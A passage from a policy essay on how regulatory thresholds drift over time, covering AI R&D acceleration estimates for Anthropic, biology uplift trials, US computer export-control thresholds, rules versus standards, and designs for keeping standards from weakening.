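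The two readings of the old wording set very different thresholds. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Models improve through better methods and more computation, and faster researchers speed up only the methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods also takes computation for experiments. If labor and computation matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the improvement needed in methods. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, researchers' productivity doubles long before progress does, so fixing the date of a baseline doesn't help much if people disagree about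 which to measure.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own estimate of Anthropic's pace after its staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

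The estimate depends on how METR measured the earlier period. Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been understated, which would make the later improvement look faster. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

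Anthropic wrote in a public August report that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an unpublished version, the company considered it plausible that the pace had already more than doubled, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

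On November 9, in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company expects its research to go.

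### Why last year is a poor baseline

AP (2026) summarized METR's finding as development moving "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That was fair in November 2026, but it would make a bad permanent test, because a pace that rose by 50% every year would never meet it, however fast development became.

| Year | Pace of progress | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
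| 0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

A company that compared its pace of progress with year 0 would cross a threshold of two in the second year. If it compared its pace only with the previous year's, it would never cross the threshold, even though by year 4 it would be making five years of progress in one year. The annual comparison also misses a fast pace that has stopped rising. If Anthropic kept improving its models at the October 2026 rate for another year, comparing that year with the one before would give a factor of one, the same as if progress had never sped up.

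Anthropic's baseline avoids this because it is a past period. But the policy identifies that period by how much AI contributed, so someone has to decide when that contribution became large. If AI was already speeding up the company's research in 2025, METR's reference period was too fast and the true acceleration is greater than 1.9. If a later reviewer chose 2026 as the last ordinary year, a doubling would mean roughly four times the pace of 2024. OpenAI uses a calendar year for a similar purpose. One test for its highest level of AI self-improvement is whether, for several months, models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

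### What should the control group be allowed to use?

For biological weapons, researchers can measure marginal risk directly by giving some novices access to AI and comparing them with a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted hands-on biology tasks in a laboratory. The two groups started with similar experience of techniques such as pipetting and growing cells, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points out of 30. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

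This is better evidence about weapons than a written test, because someone who knows the right procedure can still contaminate the cells. But a trial of this size can detect only large effects. If 20% of novices succeeded without AI, the rate with AI would have to be about 40% for a trial with about 76 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, the size of one step in the example of ten releases, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group, so even honest and careful testing could miss every step.

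AI made much more difference to work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices using AI had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for a control group with ordinary internet access. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The two groups did about equally well on one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

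The meaning of "ordinary internet access" is changing because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20% with an ordinary search engine today, and 22% with a new model. The model appears to raise the success rate by a tenth if the control group uses today's search engine, but to more than double it if the control group uses the tools of 2021.

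The right control group depends on what the researchers want to know. If they are asking whether releasing one more model would make much difference, the control group should be free to use whatever people ordinarily use, including AI search. Measuring how much AI has raised the danger overall requires a control group without AI, and OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons calls for something close to this.

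Excluding AI from the baseline gets harder every year. Researchers can block chatbots and hide AI answers, but people have used AI to write many of the remaining pages. Archived pages from 2021 would be closer to the old baseline, but participants might have learned their biology from a chatbot at school. Researchers could instead reuse an old control group's results. They would then have to repeat the same tasks with similar people, and any difference in the laboratory or teaching could look like an effect of AI.

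### The case against a frozen baseline

A rule that measures risk against a fixed baseline can block help that is already freely available. Suppose that in 2028 someone releases an open model that gives novices substantial help with dangerous biology, and thousands of people download it. A start-up then builds a biology tutor with the same abilities. The tutor gives meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, so a rule like OpenAI's would require strong safeguards. These would make the tutor refuse some of its students' questions, but they wouldn't stop a terrorist from using the free model. This could happen often, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

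The objection is right about the tutor, but it depends on the free model being a real substitute. An open model may need expensive hardware or the skill to set it up, and the novices the rule is meant to stop are the least likely to have either. Treating such a model as equal to a tutor that works on any phone would repeat the mistake of treating a court file in a distant basement as already known to everyone.

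Marginal risk is also misleading when several companies offer the same ability. If ten companies each sell a hosted model that can help with a biological weapon, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, because customers would go to the other nine. A regulator considering each company separately would have no reason to act against any of them, even if acting against all ten would remove the danger. No such joint action is possible for the free model of 2028, because nobody can recall the copies.

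## Ways to keep a standard from drifting

Governments struggled to keep technical thresholds current long before they regulated AI. The United States requires a license to export fast computers to certain countries, because buyers could use them to design weapons or break codes. From the early 1990s until 2006, regulators measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

### Export controls on computers

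*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the threshold's revisions. For 1996 onward, the table gives the speed above which civilian buyers in countries such as China or Russia needed a license. Military buyers there had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | The old level was outdated |
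| 1996 | 7,000 | Slower machines were too common to control |
| 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Such computers were widely on sale |
| 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left |
| 2002 | 190,000 | New servers would soon reach this speed |
| 2006 | Replaced by a new measure | MTOPS overrated ordinary chips |

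The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years. Part of the rise was catching up, since 195 MTOPS was already out of date by 1993. But even from the 1994 level it rose 127-fold, while a chip that doubled in speed every eighteen months would have become about 39 times as fast. Ordinary machines also contained more chips by then, and the 2002 threshold was roughly the speed of a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

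The Bureau of Export Administration, which ran the controls for the Commerce Department, defended this approach to Congress in 1997. It estimated that nobody could stop the spread of computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995, or below 7,000 two years later. It also said that a limit of 2,000 might soon cover video games.

A law passed that November required the President to justify each increase to Congress by addressing whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. They dealt mostly with the computers' availability, and gave poor evidence even for that. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 study, concluded that foreign suppliers had not affected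 American exporters' sales.

The 2002 increase had the weakest support. Industry representatives told officials that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available early that year, and the President's report named ten companies as producers. GAO checked with all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making them. The Commerce Department had not commissioned its own study of foreign supply, because industry had made its case informally.

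GAO, however, did not think the old limits worked. Its *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters capable of 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. If anyone could build a cluster, raising the limit gave buyers little computing power they could not already get. But experts at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that they did not match a stand-alone supercomputer.

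This history fits premise 3 well, because officials based the threshold on the computers available on the market and raised it as faster ones appeared. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. Exporting that machine required a license in 1992, but ten years later China could buy a computer almost 200 times as fast without a license. Over that time, the older machine had become easier to buy but no less useful for designing a fighter.

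### A better measure, and two forgotten numbers

In 2006, the United States adopted a new measure agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS gave ordinary chips too much credit and arguably gave too little to vector supercomputers, the expensive machines that mattered most for national security. In simplified form, the new measure is

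APP = 0.9V + 0.3N,

where APP stands for adjusted peak performance, and V and N are the peak speeds of a computer's vector processors and its other processors, in trillions of high-precision calculations per second. The threshold was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at a speed of 0.83 and an ordinary one at 2.5.

The new measure separated the two kinds of computer better, but its threshold also kept rising. *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly BXA), raised it from 29 to 70, about 93 times the 2006 level. The governments expected this to leave enough room for "a few years' growth". The Bureau predicted no change in the number of license applications, because the increase only kept pace with the technology.

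Other numbers in the same regulations hardly changed. Officials had exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review. Once the main threshold passed 500, no controlled computer was that slow, so the exemption applied to nothing. The Bureau admitted in 2006 that it had "repeatedly overlooked" this number.

A separate anti-terrorism control still applied to computers rated at 6 MTOPS or more, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s. New desktop computers in 2004 were 1,000 to 2,000 times as fast. The Bureau kept the threshold, converting it to the new measure and rounding it up to 0.00001. By then the control covered practically every computer on sale.

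### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, which lawmakers define before people act, from standards, which courts define in large part afterward. For example, a legislature can list the chemicals that factories may not release into the water, or it can ban the release of "hazardous" substances and let courts decide which ones qualify. The list takes more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so it makes sense for things people do often.

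A list goes out of date because it stays the same until someone amends it. If chemists find that another solvent causes cancer, factories can legally keep releasing it until someone adds it to the list. Under a standard that covers hazardous substances, a court can treat the solvent as hazardous without any new law. Kaplow (1997) writes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that with standards "change may occur implicitly". This is useful when the change is welcome, but the effect of the words "in general public use" in *Kyllo* can also change implicitly as more people buy thermal cameras.

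Kaplow does not think rules necessarily change more slowly than standards, since legislators often revise tax codes and agencies revise regulations. Officials revised the computer threshold seven times in eight years, while courts have used the same test for reasonable expectations of privacy since 1967. The choice between a rule and a standard therefore affects whether somebody has to decide to change the law, but not how often the law changes or in which direction. Europe's definition of personal data is also a standard, and it gets stricter as identifying people gets easier.

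### Designs that need no updating

A dated baseline stops a comparison from moving. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, refers to the tools of 2021. American export rules list features that exempt military helmets from a control, and one is that the helmet was first manufactured before 1970. Modern helmets will never qualify, however common they become. A date works well for helmets because a manufacturer can prove when it made them. It works less well for a capability, because somebody has to reconstruct what people could do in 2021, and the rule may eventually cover things that everyone considers harmless.

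A ceiling on absolute harm requires no comparison with other tools. American nuclear regulations limit the radiation dose that a licensed operation may give any member of the public to one millisievert a year, apart from a few exceptions. An operator cannot excuse a higher dose by showing that a neighboring plant emits more. But the limit applies to each operation separately, and it depends on an instrument that measures the harm, which does not exist for lost privacy. California's SB 53 also uses absolute figures, defining a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. However, these figures determine which risks a developer must plan for and do not cap the risk.

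Lawmakers can also ban a specific use, as the EU did with untargeted scraping for face-recognition databases. Similarly, alongside their speed limits, the export rules required exporters to get a license for a computer of any speed if they knew the buyer would use it to develop weapons of mass destruction. In 1997 this requirement applied to laptops as well as supercomputers, so faster chips did not weaken it.

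The weakness of the export rule based on use was that exporters and officials had to know how a computer would be used. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license requirement, and Russia agreed to move them to a civilian center only after two years of negotiations. In January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, although some of the machines were no longer fast enough to need a license. Better technology does not weaken a ban on a use, but cheaper technology can lead to more violations than inspectors have time to find.

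### Designs that update the number

Automatic indexing changes a number by formula, without a new decision each time. California's consumer privacy law covers businesses whose revenue exceeds a set amount, among others. The state adjusts that amount for inflation every two years, and in 2025 it rose from $25 million to $26.625 million. Inflation indexing works for revenue, but it would move a threshold based on the cost of inference in the wrong direction, because that cost falls while consumer prices generally rise. If a privacy law applied only to profiles that cost more than $50 to compile, raising the $50 with inflation would weaken the law further.

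An index for inference would have to track the price of inference itself, and whoever designed it would have to choose a task, a model and an acceptable error rate. Forecasts are a poor substitute because a limit based on a forecast is only as reliable as the forecast. In December 2005, the Wassenaar countries set one limit, for computer software and technology, at 0.04 because manufacturers projected that a chip in production by the end of 2007 would score 0.0384. The industry's forecast for Itanium servers had already failed in 2002.

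Scheduled review makes officials look at a rule regularly but does not require them to change it. For example, SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether the legislature should update definitions such as "frontier model". The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and legislators are free to ignore them.

Even reviewers who can change the text may miss outdated provisions. The Wassenaar countries have revised their control lists every year since 1996, yet one entry kept its 1996 parameters until they agreed to delete it in December 2021. By then, manufacturers were using all four of the processes it covered for ordinary products such as golf clubs and cars. Reviewers probably pay most attention to the entries that companies complain about, and few people complain when a protection has become too weak.

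Delegated updating lets an agency change a standard itself, without reopening the whole law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold for systemic-risk models when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

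The Commission had not used this power to update the threshold by late July 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported a year earlier that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. The Commission decides when an update is necessary, although the word "shall" suggests a duty.

### Updates that weaken a rule

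Anyone who can update a rule can also loosen it. All seven revisions of the computer threshold between 1994 and 2002 raised it, and the last began with a letter from an industry coalition. Bertuzzi reports that France and Germany wanted the AI Act's threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Article 51(3) does not forbid such an increase, and its reference to the state of the art even supports one, because a threshold that follows the largest training runs has to rise as those runs grow.

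Requiring reasons and a waiting period did not prevent this in the American case. A 2000 Federal Register notice describes a 180-day wait between the President's report to Congress and a change in the level at which exporters had to notify the government. By 2006 the wait was 60 days. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report on the new measure still did not fully address the three points the law required. The increases went ahead despite this criticism.

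Legislators can set a stronger condition by letting regulators relax duties only if protection does not fall. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit some duties for certain high-risk AI systems only if other EU product law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. A court could check whether the Commission had met these requirements. A similar condition would be harder to write for a compute threshold, because people disagree about how much protection a given number of operations provides.

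A power only to tighten a standard would also cause problems. If Congress had let officials lower the computer threshold after 1992 but never raise it, exporters would have needed licenses for most personal computers by 1997. Officials would have spent their time on office computers instead of looking for weapons laboratories.

### Deleting data quickly

Lawmakers can also replace a lost practical obstacle with a legal one, such as a warrant requirement or a deadline for deleting data, which limits how much data anyone can analyze. New Hampshire requires police to delete license-plate data within three minutes, with exceptions for cases such as an arrest or a match with a wanted or missing person.

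In Norfolk, where police keep plate data for 21 days, the cameras would record a car like the plaintiffs' dozens of times before the first record expired. A three-minute deadline usually allows only one sighting, so a model that could identify an opioid patient from three sightings would have too little data. The shorter deadline also prevents police from looking up where a car was last week, which can matter in a murder investigation.

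The deletion deadline does not apply to copies that other people hold. Cameras in Massachusetts, for example, may keep records of a New Hampshire driver who commutes to Boston. If the deadline covered only photographs, police could keep conclusions drawn from them, so the law has to cover the conclusions too.

### One rule on personal profiles

Suppose a state wants to protect people from companies that use AI to compile profiles of them. The first draft of its law requires consent for any profile that the public "could not readily compile". A profile initially costs $100, mostly for a researcher's work. Better AI then cuts the cost to $1, so a company that spends $1 million a year on profiles can compile a million of them instead of 10,000. Assume that one profile in 100,000 leads to a case of stalking.

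| Version of the rule | At $100 a profile | At $1 a profile |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Consent needed | No consent needed |
| Dated baseline: what the public could not readily compile in 2021 | Consent needed | Consent needed |
| Harm ceiling: five stalking cases a year per company | One case expected in ten years | Ten cases expected a year, so the company must cut back |
| Indexed fee that keeps the total cost at $100 | No fee | $99 fee |
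| First draft with annual recommendations | Consent needed | No consent needed until the legislature acts |
| First draft with delegated updating | Consent needed | No consent needed until the regulator acts |
| Ban on using profiles to set insurance prices | Use forbidden | Use forbidden |
| Deletion of source data after 30 days | $100 to rebuild a profile | $1 to rebuild a profile |

The dated baseline, the harm ceiling, the indexed fee and the ban still bind after the hundredfold fall in cost. The ceiling even becomes stricter in practice, because it had no effect while profiles were expensive. But if ten companies each compiled 100,000 profiles, each would expect only one case a year, so none would reach the ceiling even though they would expect ten cases in total. Enforcing the ceiling would also require tracing each case to a profile.

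The fee restores the old price of a search exactly, along with its faults. A charity that looks for lost relatives would have to pay $99 a search, but a stalker who ran an AI agent at home would pay nothing. The insurance ban protects people from higher premiums, but employers and landlords could still use the same profiles.

Deletion does much less here than it does for plate data. The New Hampshire police cannot photograph past traffic again, but a company that built a profile from public posts can collect them again. The deadline therefore deters the company only to the extent that rebuilding the profile is expensive. This makes the deadline another standard that depends on cost, and it loses 99% of its force, just as the first draft does.

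The dated baseline covers the most profiles, including harmless ones. A website that summarized a plumber's reviews, license history and past jobs might need the plumber's consent. The state could let a regulator exempt such profiles, though the regulator could misuse that power. But if the regulator did nothing, people would keep their protection, whereas they would lose it under the versions with annual recommendations or delegated updating.
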